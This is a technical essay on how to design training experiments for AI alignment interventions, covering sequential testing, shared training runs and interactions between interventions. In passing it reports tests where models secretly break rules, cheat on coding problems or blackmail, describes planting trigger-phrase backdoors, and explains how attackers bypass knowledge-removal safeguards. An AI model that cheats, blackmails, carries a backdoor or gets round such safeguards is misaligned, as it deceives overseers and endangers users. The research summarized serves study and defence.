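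The third step favors uncertain recipes as well as promising ones. In an invented example with a single score, the best result so far is 50. Four trees all predict 50.5 for recipe X, so its expected improvement is 0.5. For recipe Y they predict 40, 46, 50 and 56. The average is only 48, but one tree predicts an improvement of 6 and the others predict none, so the expected improvement is 1.5 and the program trains Y. Liu and colleagues had scores for several subjects, so they used a measure of how much a recipe would extend the best available trade-offs between subjects.

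A search completed 8 to 17 trials in 20 hours on one GPU. At best, it brought the 4-billion-parameter model to an average score of 53.8, compared with 40.8 for the better of two other automated systems. Most of this advantage seems to come from the organized list of options and the fixed training code. The score fell to 40.3 when Liu and colleagues removed both and let the agent design each trial freely, but only to 51.9 when they kept both and picked recipes by the agent's stated confidence instead of the random forests.

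The program waits for five completed trials before it fits the forests, so in the shortest search they chose at most three recipes. Liu and colleagues did not compare the search with a balanced fraction of the same size, so the results don't show whether choosing recipes in sequence was better than planning them all in advance. They also point out that their trials often differed in several choices at once, so they could not isolate the effect of any one.

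This kind of search best suits a team that has many options, runs that need little compute, and mainly wants a good recipe. The tests in this study measured skills, and developers usually want higher scores on those. A search for a low misalignment rate would need a second score for usefulness, or it might settle on a model that refuses everything.

### When to stop repeating a comparison

Early results can also decide how many replicates to train. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets inspectors examine items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each item, the inspector calculates how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. The test ends when this ratio rises above (1 − β)/α or falls below β/(1 − α), where α is the acceptable rate of false positives and β is the acceptable rate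 of missed effects.

Suppose a team trains pairs of models, one with an intervention and one without, and wants to know whether the intervention removes 4 points or nothing. If replicates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference within a pair has a variance of 8. A pair in which the intervention removes *d* points then adds

(4/8)(*d* − 4/2) = (*d* − 2)/2

to the logarithm of the ratio. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the team stops and accepts the effect at a total of 2.89, or stops and rejects it at −2.25. If the first three pairs show improvements of 5, 4 and 6 points, the total goes from 1.5 to 2.5 to 4.5, and the team stops after the third. On average the test needs about three pairs, whether the effect is 4 points or zero. A test with a fixed number of pairs would need five for the same error rates. Wald's method requires a good estimate of the standard deviation, however,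 and few teams have one for large runs.

Many researchers instead run an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop when it comes out positive. Every look gives chance another opportunity. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how often this procedure finds an effect that doesn't exist, when each test has a nominal error rate of 5 percent and the batches are equal in size:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
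|---|---|
| **1** | 5% |
| **2** | 8% |
| **3** | 11% |
| **5** | 14% |
| **10** | 19% |
| **20** | 25% |

Group-sequential designs, which are common in medical trials, correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. An ordinary test requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For five looks, Stuart Pocock's rule requires 2.41 every time, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look. If the team in the example looked after each of five pairs, the O'Brien–Fleming rule would let it stop after the first pair only for a difference of about 13 points. After the fifth, the team would need 2.6 points, compared with 2.5 for a single test, so the option to stop early for an enormous effect barely raises the final threshold.

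If the team stops early only to abandon an intervention that looks useless, this can't raise the rate of false positives, but it makes the team more likely to miss a real effect.

Box objected to applying significance tests to every step of an investigation. He compared discovery to a detective following a promising clue without proof, and the final test to a trial. A team that trains a second batch because the first looked promising risks wasting only the compute for those runs. It needs strict error rates when it announces that an intervention works, and by then it should have new data.

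### Whether small or short runs predict the final result

These methods save compute only if early, low-compute results help predict the final ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this for pretraining data by training 1,050 models, using 25 datasets at 14 model sizes with three seeds each. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether a small model's results correctly predicted which dataset was better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds.

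Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each of these models also trained on proportionally less text, so it used about 2 percent as much compute as a large model. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes did no better for the same compute. This suggests that a team should run all its small-scale experiments at one model size, the largest its compute allows.

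How well small models predicted full-size results depended on the test. Tiny models were informative on an easy science benchmark, but almost nothing short of the full-size runs was informative on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Predictions were better where the datasets led to widely different scores and replicates varied little. They also improved when Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of the share of questions they answered correctly. An alignment team could similarly record the probability of the misaligned action instead of counting how often the model picks it.

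In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20 percent of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They then used ten sets of pretraining runs to simulate stopping most runs early. Watching *n* runs for the first 20 percent and continuing *m* of them uses 0.2 + 0.8*m*/*n* of the compute needed to finish them all, or a quarter if one run of 16 continues. Continuing only the run that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favored gave a final loss that exceeded the best in the set by, on average, no more than 1 percent of the set's range of losses. Continuing the runs that led at the 20 percent mark did as well only when a quarter or half of the set continued.

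The forecasts helped most when the early results did not predict the final ones. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20 percent of training. In 36 pairs that differed in this change, the model that was ahead early on finished ahead 46 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were given a description of the change, predicted the winner correctly every time. A team that uses successive halving could likewise avoid dropping a recipe early if it expects the benefits to appear late in training.

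For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than keeping the runs currently in the lead. They were also poor at warning of runs that would later fail. The best general monitor caught 41 percent of failures when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The pretraining savings also concern loss, which usually falls smoothly, while a misalignment rate may not.

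### A ranking that reversed after post-training

Tice and colleagues provide an example of an alignment result that changed direction late in training. Besides the models with documents about well-behaved AI, they trained three on similar documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action. The table shows how often each model picked that action before and after post-training:

| Misalignment documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
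|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| **Throughout training** | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| **Midtraining only** | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| **Continued pretraining only** | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The model that had read about misaligned AI throughout training was 6 points worse than the baseline before post-training and 8 points better afterwards. It was also 13 to 16 points better with the three prompts that describe the model's role. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target that behavior. Each row is a single run, so chance may have contributed. But if replicates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, even the 8-point gap is nearly three times its standard error.

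A team that judged the models before post-training would have reached the wrong conclusion about these documents and saved almost no compute, because the supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the earlier stages.

A team might take another shortcut and try documents in a short extra stage, which takes far less compute than adding them throughout training. The later rows show that such a trial can be misleading. It would have worked for the documents about well-behaved AI, since both timings led to similarly low final rates. But the misalignment documents raised the rate by 11 points when added in the short stage and lowered it by 8 when added throughout training.

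Overall, the scores before post-training were still informative. Tice and colleagues scored 11 of their models both before and after post-training. In 46 of the 55 possible pairs, or 84 percent, the model with the lower rate before post-training also had the lower rate afterwards, which is close to the figure for small models in DataDecide. The earlier scores correctly ordered all 30 pairs that compare a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with one that was not. Among the six models trained on these documents, they correctly ordered only 8 of 15 pairs, about what chance would give. The earlier scores could therefore be used to tell that the documents help, but not to decide when to add them or whether to filter as well.

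### A test in a larger model

A test that takes little compute can also mislead by measuring the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the Tice experiment in a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers started three runs from the same pretrained model. One trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number of misalignment documents and one on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The researchers left out safety training so it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

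The models ranked in the expected order on the original study's multiple-choice scenarios. The gaps between them were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the scenarios with no matching documents.

The order did not hold in seven tests of the models' behavior in conversation. The two models that had read documents scored about the same on five of them. The model with good examples did better on a blackmail test, while the one with bad examples did better on a set of difficult ethical trade-offs. On every test, both scored at least as well as the model that had read no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than what the AI in the documents does. The three runs can't separate this from the effect of extra training on any text. Separating them would take a fourth run with documents on an unrelated subject.

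In the agentic tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. The model with good examples did best on two of these tests and worst on another, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly. On most of the conversation tests, scores improved during reinforcement learning, and this mattered more than which documents a model was trained on.

The documents may still be useful, since there was only one run of each kind, the dose may have been too low, and the documents entered only after pretraining. But a team that screened interventions with the multiple-choice scenarios would have confidently promoted this one, then found no clear benefit in the agentic tests. Early stages of a search should therefore test at least a rough version of the behavior the team ultimately cares about, even if the score is noisier. This is hard with small models.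 Tice and colleagues used simple questions partly because their models lacked the skills for agentic tasks.

### The winner looks better than it is

Even when early results are a good guide, luck can account for a large share of the winner's lead. If 16 recipes are equally good and the standard deviation between replicates is 2 points, the best of the 16 scores will on average be about 3.5 points too high. More realistically, suppose the recipes' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will then appear to beat the average recipe by about 5 points, and on average half of that lead will be luck.

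Successive halving reduces this bias if each round starts afresh with new seeds. A recipe that was lucky in the first round then has to score well again, and the final choice is between only two new scores. Continuing the runs from checkpoints saves 24 units, but any lasting effect of a lucky seed then stays with the recipe until the end.

Testing the winner again only partly solves the problem. Liu and colleagues tested each model on half of the questions in most benchmarks during the search, then tested the winner on all of them. The averages changed by at most 0.8 points. But the full set included the questions that had helped to select the winner, and they tested the same trained model both times. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how another model trained on the same recipe would score.

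The usual remedy is to retrain both the winner and the baseline with fresh seeds and base the estimate only on the new runs, preferably with new test questions. In the example with 16 recipes, the 40-unit search plus two fresh runs each of the winner and the baseline comes to 72 units, still well below 128. If the top two recipes are close, it makes sense to retrain both, because the runner-up may be the better one.

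Four fresh runs of the winner and four of the baseline give a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. If the true improvement is 2.5 points, the 95 percent interval will often include zero, so confirming a modest gain takes more than eight runs. A team can easily run that many short fine-tunes. But if the models are trained from scratch and the team has used its whole compute budget on the search, it will have to report an improvement it knows is overestimated.

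## The case for testing several interventions in a single run

A training run involves billions of documents, and many interventions change only a few of them. A team that wants to know whether a model will learn a false fact from 50 documents can plant the fact in a run it already needs for something else. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) proposed making this a standard method. Each experiment changes its own small part of the data and has its own test. If no experiment affects another's test results, a team can measure the effects of all of them with one treated model and one baseline.

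### Ten experiments in one model

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo 2 models. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter version from scratch on 210 billion tokens, changing 3.7 billion of them (1.8 percent) to run ten experiments. The institute had already trained the same model without the experiments, using the same initial weights and data order, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had to retrain only the last 10,000 of the baseline's 100,000 steps. The run with all ten experiments took 15 days on eight GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU hours, compared with about 29,000 for ten separate runs.

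One experiment added texts about invented subjects, such as a government on Mars. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how well the model had learned the facts and adjusted how often they would appear. By the end, the model correctly answered 25 percent of questions about these facts. Another experiment replaced 0.09 percent of the data with math word problems, and the model learned to solve some problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on.

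Five experiments repeated earlier studies. One planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. In this case, the phrase made the model repeat its prompt. Another experiment added benchmark questions and their answers to the training data. Adding a question 4 times raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and adding it 144 times raised accuracy by 19 points.

Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced all five earlier findings, but they checked for the same general pattern, not the same effect size. They might not have noticed if one experiment had reduced another's effect by a third. The leaked answers had less effect than in the original study, which they attribute to forgetting. They reported no results for two of the ten experiments.

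The experiments barely changed the model's general ability. The model answered 55.2 percent of held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5 percent for the baseline. Bordt and Pawelczyk also ran the experiments on models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that the effects generally grew with model size.

### Checking for dependence

Let *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) be the score on test *i* after training with the set *S* of experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every experiment *i* and every set *T* of the others, *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>({*i*} ∪ *T*) has the same distribution as *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>({*i*}). If the experiments are independent, a team can estimate the effect of experiment *i* by subtracting the score on test *i* with no experiments from the score with all of them.

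Interventions that do not interact may still not be independent in this sense. Suppose adding documents always lowers the misalignment rate by 20 points and filtering always lowers it by 10. The two do not interact, but each changes the score the team would use to measure the other.

Training every combination to check for independence would defeat the purpose. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead used short continuations of an existing run:

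1. Take a checkpoint from the baseline run. They used the one at step 100,000, after 210 billion tokens.
2. Train it for another 100 steps, replacing about 1 percent of the data with the data from one experiment. Then run the tests for all the experiments.
3. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat this for each of the other experiments. The results form a table with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each test. The diagonal shows each experiment's effect on its own test, and the other entries show side effects.
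4. Continue from the checkpoint once more with the data from all the experiments, and add the scores as a final row. If the experiments are independent, this row should match the diagonal.
5. Train the checkpoint on ordinary data for 2,000 steps and run the tests every 100 steps. A side effect counts as significant if it is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 scores.

For nine experiments this takes 3,000 steps, 3 percent as many as the main run.

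To confirm that the method could detect dependence between experiments, the researchers first tried it on ten standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. In their own experiments, they found no significant side effects of one experiment on another. For example, training on the math problems raised accuracy on the math test by 45.4 points and left the other scores almost unchanged. They also found no dependence at a much later checkpoint or in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

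The threshold in step 5 is high. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 scores averages 3.7 standard deviations. Two ordinary scores differ by more than the observed gap only about 2 percent of the time. This keeps false alarms rare, but a real side effect of two or three standard deviations would usually go unnoticed.

The check also doesn't work for experiments that remove text. Bordt and Pawelczyk had to leave out their tenth experiment because it required a model that had never seen certain passages, and the checkpoint had already seen them. A filter on pretraining data has the same problem, since training for 100 steps without stories about hostile AI won't undo what the model has already learned from them.

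### Dependence that a short check can miss

Researchers can check more directly by training models with fewer of the experiments. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied memorization by inserting three kinds of text into the training data of a single run: passages that stood in for copyrighted work, personal information and benchmark questions. They also trained three 1-billion-parameter models with one kind each, and the combined model matched each of them on the tests for that kind of text. Including the baseline, this took five runs, one more than testing each intervention separately would have taken. They saved runs at a larger scale, where they trained combined models with 8 billion parameters without repeating the check.

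Texts of the same kind did sometimes affect each other. After the models trained on some questions from WinoGrande, a language benchmark, they did worse on other WinoGrande questions.

All the experiments in a run change the same parameters, so some interference is always possible. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), including Bordt, treat this interference as a central threat to single-run studies. They also warn that continuing from a checkpoint may measure a different effect from including the same data in the original training. This warning also applies to the dependence check.

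In alignment training, the effect of one intervention can remain hidden until another is applied. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Models trained on the documents showed almost no sign of either behavior. But after further fine-tuning on answers in the rubber-duck style, they also began to discourage human friendships. Across three such characters and two models, the character's second behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses. The same fine-tuning without the documents never produced it.

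Hahm and colleagues then added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of responses, although no document connected that style with whisky. If a team had added these two sets of documents as separate experiments, a check before fine-tuning would have shown no sign of this interaction.

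A team can reduce this risk by putting each continued checkpoint through its planned fine-tuning before running the tests. Three interventions would require five rounds of fine-tuning: one for each intervention, one for all three together and one for none. If each round used about 4 billion tokens, as supervised fine-tuning did in the Tice experiment, the total would be 20 billion tokens, or about 4 percent of a full run. The fine-tuning should be the same as the final model will get. When Hahm and colleagues used similar but different fine-tuning data, the second behavior appeared in at most 10 percent of responses.

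Side effects can also be larger than the effect a team wants to measure. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the midtraining of a small OLMo 2 model with new documents inserted. They had matched documents into 7,814 pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The held-out scientific papers became 0.042 nats per token more predictable than in the original run, probably because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper once added only another 0.023. Someone who compared the two models on the inserted papers alone would have attributed the whole 0.065 to the model having seen those papers.

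Banaei and colleagues subtracted the change in each held-out partner, which removed most of the shared side effect. Each pair acts as a small experiment within the run, so they could also measure the average effect precisely. Alignment researchers could use the same approach for planted facts or trigger phrases, but it requires many similar items and gives only their average effect.

### When every intervention targets the same behavior

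The five interventions in the sixteen-run example all aim to reduce misaligned behavior. If a team applies all five in one run and measures the rate of harmful actions, it learns only their joint effect. In the earlier invented example, the 22-point drop with both documents and filtering could come from the documents, the filter or both, and testing the same model on more scenarios can't show which.

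Giving each intervention its own test may not help. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 64 datasets, with two seeds per dataset, and testing for eight behaviors. Each dataset was intended to produce one target behavior, but every dataset produced at least one other behavior with both seeds. Fine-tuning on a whole dataset is a much stronger intervention than replacing 1 percent of pretraining text, but developers do much of alignment training this way.

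To separate interventions that share an outcome, a team has to train several models with different combinations of them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this on a very large scale by treating every training image as an intervention. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs with 50,000 training images, and trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the images. For each test image, they measured how strongly each network favored the correct label over the alternatives, and fitted the equation

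predicted score = θ<sub>0</sub> + θ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + θ<sub>50,000</sub>*x*<sub>50,000</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the network trained on image *i* and 0 if it did not. They used a fitting method that sets many of the weights to zero, because most training images should have little effect on any particular test image. For new random halves, the correlation between the predictions and the average actual scores was above 0.99.

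Each weight is essentially a main effect. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that if each training example is included at random and no penalty shrinks the weights toward zero, the best-fitting θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the average change in the score when example *i* is added. The remaining error comes entirely from interactions. Expressed as a share of the variation between configurations, this error is the interaction strength that Frey's group measured.

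The random halves are thus a fraction of a factorial design, chosen by chance. In a balanced fraction, the other main effects cancel exactly out of each main effect's estimate, but in a random one they cancel only approximately, so part of each leaks in. With *N* runs, the leak is typically about 1/√*N* of the other effect's size, which is 25 percent for 16 runs and 0.2 percent for 300,000. A team with five interventions and 16 runs should therefore use a balanced fraction. Random subsets are more useful when there are thousands of items to test and each run takes very little compute. The 300,000 networks took 17 seconds each, or about 1,400 GPU hours in total, which is 7 percent of what one model took in the Tice experiment.

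Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid so much retraining. *DsDm* (2024) describes fitting the equation to retrained models as the best way to estimate the weights, but one that takes a lot of compute. Other methods estimate the influence of training data from a model's gradients, although the assumptions behind some of them fail for large networks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared families of such methods and found that the pattern of agreement among them changes little across models and datasets, so if two methods disagree, trying them on another model is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. *f-INE* (2025) treats the influence of a group of examples as a hypothesis test that allows for randomness in training. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers repeat only part of a training run. They return to an earlier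 checkpoint, edit the batches that followed and train on them again.

### Alignment questions that fit

Shared runs are best suited to studying planted behaviors. A team might want to know how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor and whether safety training removes it. It could invent 60 trigger phrases, each with its own harmless response, and randomly assign each phrase to appear in 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents. One run would show how often the backdoors work at each number of documents, and the phrases that appeared in none would serve as controls. Wei and colleagues used a similar method to study memorization, randomly assigning each text to appear between 0 and 256 times.

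Baines and colleagues' study of trading-ship dispatchers could be extended in the same way. A team could invent several professions, write a charter for each and vary the number of documents. The charters would need to have little in common, because if they all teach obedience to rules, a model may learn that general lesson from one charter and apply it to the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise similar caution when two experiments target similar behaviors or change a large share of the data.

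Suppose a dependence check on three interventions gives these changes in percentage points. The figures are invented, and ordinary fluctuations are within 3 points.

| Continued training on | Trigger phrase works | Harmful actions | Admits mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger documents** | +60 | 0 | +1 |
| **Documents about well-behaved AI** | 0 | −12 | +6 |
| **Reflections on values** | +1 | −7 | +9 |
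| **All three** | +59 | −15 | +12 |

The trigger documents pass the check, so they can share a run with the other two interventions. The documents about well-behaved AI and the reflections fail it because each clearly changes the other's test, so the team should separate their effects with a two-by-two design. The team can include the trigger documents in all four models with almost no extra compute, which also shows whether the trigger works under different conditions.

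If the team has enough compute for only one treated run, it can include all three interventions and report the joint effect of the two that failed, or leave out one of those two. It should not use the table to correct the results of a full run, for example by attributing 7 points of the drop in harmful actions to the reflections. The table comes from 100 steps at an unusually high dose, so the team can use it to spot a possible side effect but not to estimate reliably how large that effect would be after full training.

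## How often interventions change each other's effects

A team that tests each intervention alone and then combines the winners assumes that each will have about the same effect in the final recipe as it did alone. Fractional designs also assume that some interactions are small. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on how often interventions change each other's effects, and by how much. Engineers have published a lot of evidence on this question, but alignment researchers have only a few experiments, most of them incomplete.

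### The record from engineering

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, reanalyzed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. They used Lenth's method to decide which effects stood out from the noise, and called those effects active:

| Type of effect | Share active |
|---|---|
| **Main effects** | 41% |
| **Two-way interactions** | 11% |
| **Three-way interactions** | about 7% |

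Statisticians describe this pattern with three terms. Sparsity means that only a minority of the possible effects matter. Hierarchy means that main effects matter more than two-way interactions, which matter more than three-way ones. Heredity means that an interaction is more likely to be active if the main effects of its factors are. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) distinguishes strong heredity, which requires both main effects to be active, from weak heredity, which requires only one. Heredity was a strong tendency in the 113 data sets, but there were exceptions. A two-way interaction was active 33 percent of the time when both main effects were, 4.5 percent when only one was, and 0.5 percent when neither was.

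A team with five interventions has ten pairs, so at the overall rate of 11 percent it would expect about one active interaction. But that rate comes from experiments in which most factors did little. If all five interventions work, the 33 percent rate applies and the team should expect about three. Three is the better guess if model training resembles engineering, because alignment teams usually test ideas they have reason to believe in.

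Li, Sudarsanam and Frey also found that active interactions usually added to the gains from main effects when experimenters wanted to raise an outcome, and usually offset some of the reduction when they wanted to lower it. Effects that multiply would produce this pattern. Two changes that each raise an outcome by 50 percent raise it by 125 percent together, more than the sum, while two changes that each halve it lower it by only 75 percent. Since alignment teams want to lower the misalignment rate, they should expect combined interventions to lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

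The shares in the table include only interactions that are large compared with the other effects in the same experiment. By this standard, Sengupta's first seed has no active interactions, although the repeated runs showed that six of the ten were real. The 11 percent rate could therefore leave out many smaller interactions.

### Why alignment interventions might interact

Two interventions may teach the same lesson. If a model has already learned from documents that AI systems should accept correction, it has less to learn from conversations that make the same point. But the overlap can be partial. When Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories about well-adjusted AI characters to their documents about Claude's constitution, misalignment fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

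A second cause is that a rate cannot go below zero. The advice conversations lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypot tests to about 1 percent, so adding another intervention could lower it by only about one more percentage point. Measuring effects in log-odds partly corrects for this, but a harder test is more useful when rates are this low.

One intervention may also undo another. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a finished model: correcting facts, removing dangerous knowledge, and compressing the model so that it runs on less hardware. Compression often damaged the other changes. Models generally kept corrected facts better when the researchers removed unneeded weights before correcting the facts. With methods that store the weights at lower precision, the better order depended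 on the method. An ordinary on/off design has only one configuration with both interventions on, so a team that could apply them in either order has to fix the order in advance or treat it as another factor.

Training stages usually run in a fixed order, and a later stage may overwrite the effects of an earlier one. OpenAI found that midtraining on documents about misaligned AI made its model less aligned on questions closely related to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear during reasoning training. The experiment omitted safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

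Finally, an early intervention can change what a later stage can do. This kind of interaction is the hardest to anticipate because the early intervention may look harmful until the later stage has run.

### Toxic text that helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether developers should keep toxic text out of pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. There were two seeds for each mixture. An automatic rater then scored the models' responses to 3,000 prompts from 0 to 100 for toxicity. This table compares clean models with models whose training data was 10 percent forum posts, before and after direct preference optimization:

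| | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| **Without forum posts** | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| **With forum posts** | 49.5 | 27.5 |

Leaving out the posts lowers toxicity by 8.1 points before preference training but raises it by 11.4 points afterwards. The main effect, which averages these two changes, is only +1.7 points, while the interaction, half the difference between them, is 9.8. A team that chose its pretraining data by testing models before preference training would leave out the posts and end up with a toxicity of 38.9 instead of 27.5.

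A team using the adaptive one-at-a-time method would get a result that depends on which change it tries first. Suppose it starts with the forum posts included. If it tries leaving them out first, the score improves to 41.4, so it keeps that change, adds preference training and stops at 38.9. If it tries preference training first, it reaches 27.5, finds that removing the posts worsens the score, and puts them back.

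Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Li and colleagues also trained models with 5, 15 and 20 percent forum posts, and after preference training these scored 33.9, 26.9 and 29.3, all well below the clean model. The reversal was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, where the models with 10 percent forum posts scored 37.6 and the clean ones 39.3. So a team can't predict the size of the interaction without knowing which kind of post-training it will do.

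Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples of toxic language to form a clear internal representation of it, which later training can suppress. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations identified toxic text slightly more accurately when pretraining had included the forum posts. OpenAI cites this study as a possible parallel to its finding that documents about misaligned AI sometimes led to better behavior than documents about aligned AI.

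### Four snapshots and a missing combination

The stages of a training pipeline can also reinforce each other, and Kutasov and colleagues report that theirs do. In an experiment from May 2026, they prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class. The baseline had supervised fine-tuning on generic data, mostly ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. One was then fine-tuned on the same generic data, one on high-quality conversations about avoiding harm, and one on high-quality answers to questions about the model's own values.

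| | Generic data | Conversations about harm | Questions about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No constitution documents** | trained | missing | missing |
| **Constitution documents** | trained | trained | trained |

All four snapshots then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. During this training, Kutasov and colleagues tested them for agentic misalignment, for agreement with the constitution, and with a broader automated assessment. The snapshots that started out better aligned kept their lead. The researchers concluded that the improvements from documents, conversations and reinforcement learning "stack on top of each other".

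If "stack" means that the full sequence gives a better model than its earlier steps alone, the experiment supports the claim. It doesn't show that each part would still be worth including if the others were already there, because no snapshot had the high-quality conversations without the documents. Suppose the misalignment rate is 40 percent for the baseline, 30 percent with documents and generic data, and 10 percent with documents and high-quality conversations. These invented results are consistent with very different values for the missing model:

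| Rate with conversations but no documents | What the documents add to the conversations |
|---|---|
| **10%** | nothing |
| **20%** | 10 points, the same as without the conversations |
| **35%** | 25 points, much more than without them |

In the first case, a developer could drop the documents and skip that stage of training. That case is plausible on some tests, since the advice conversations alone brought Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate close to zero. But that was a different model with different conversations, and the documents may help more on the broader assessment, where there is more room to improve. Filling the two missing cells would take two more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no training on documents.

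The researchers tested all four combinations of documents and reinforcement learning by measuring the baseline and the snapshot with documents and generic data, each before and after reinforcement learning. They describe the interaction as positive. In a shorter account of the same work, Kutasov and colleagues report only that the better snapshots kept their lead. Both descriptions can be right, because a lead that stays the same in percentage points can grow in log-odds as both rates fall.

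### Two safeguards against different attacks

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did test every combination of two interventions. They wanted to release open models that lack dangerous knowledge about biology, even though anyone who downloads such a model can train it further. The first intervention was a filter that removed text on the topic from pretraining. The second was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving the rest alone. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers attacked them in several ways:

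| Test | Filter alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary questions** | helps | helps | similar to one alone |
| **Example questions and answers in the prompt** | helps | helps more | helps most |
| **Interference with internal activations** | helps | helps | helps most |
| **Prompt contains the relevant information** | no help | helps | helps |
| **Further training on the topic** | helps | soon fails | similar to the filter, perhaps slightly better |
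| **Further training, with the information in the prompt** | fails | fails | fails |

On ordinary questions, the interventions overlap because each one alone removes most of the measurable knowledge. The filtered models already scored close to chance on one version of the test, so circuit breaking could lower their scores little further. When the prompt contains the information, only circuit breaking helps, and adding the filter changes nothing. When the models are trained further on the topic, nearly all the protection comes from the filter, and the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the further training used unrelated encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filter's protection.

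How strongly the two safeguards interact depends on how a developer combines these results. Averaged over the tests, each safeguard is useful alone, and their effects overlap modestly. But an attacker will choose whichever method works, so a developer may care most about the worst result. Among attacks that use a single method, neither safeguard alone changes the worst result much, because an attacker can get around the filter by putting the information in the prompt and around circuit breaking by training the model further. Only the two together improve it, so by this measure each safeguard's benefit depends entirely on the other. An attacker who uses both methods at once still defeats the combination. A team should decide whether to use the average or the worst result before it chooses a design.

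O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false information about the filtered topic, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge harder to recover. This did not convincingly improve on the filter alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge tests. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, the documents partly undid the filter's measured benefit without teaching the models anything true.

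### The same data on different base models

An intervention's effect can depend on something the team never varies, such as the base model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,070 models to study this in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors*. For their main comparison, they took ten base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each and trained each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. They then measured the change on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

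Some effects were consistent across base models. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general collections of instructions and answers, usually improved results, and mathematics data helped most with mathematics. FLAN, a collection built from older language tests, lowered most scores. But some base models gained from almost every dataset, while others gained little from any. Models from the same family tended to respond similarly. The main language of a model's earlier training made surprisingly little difference.

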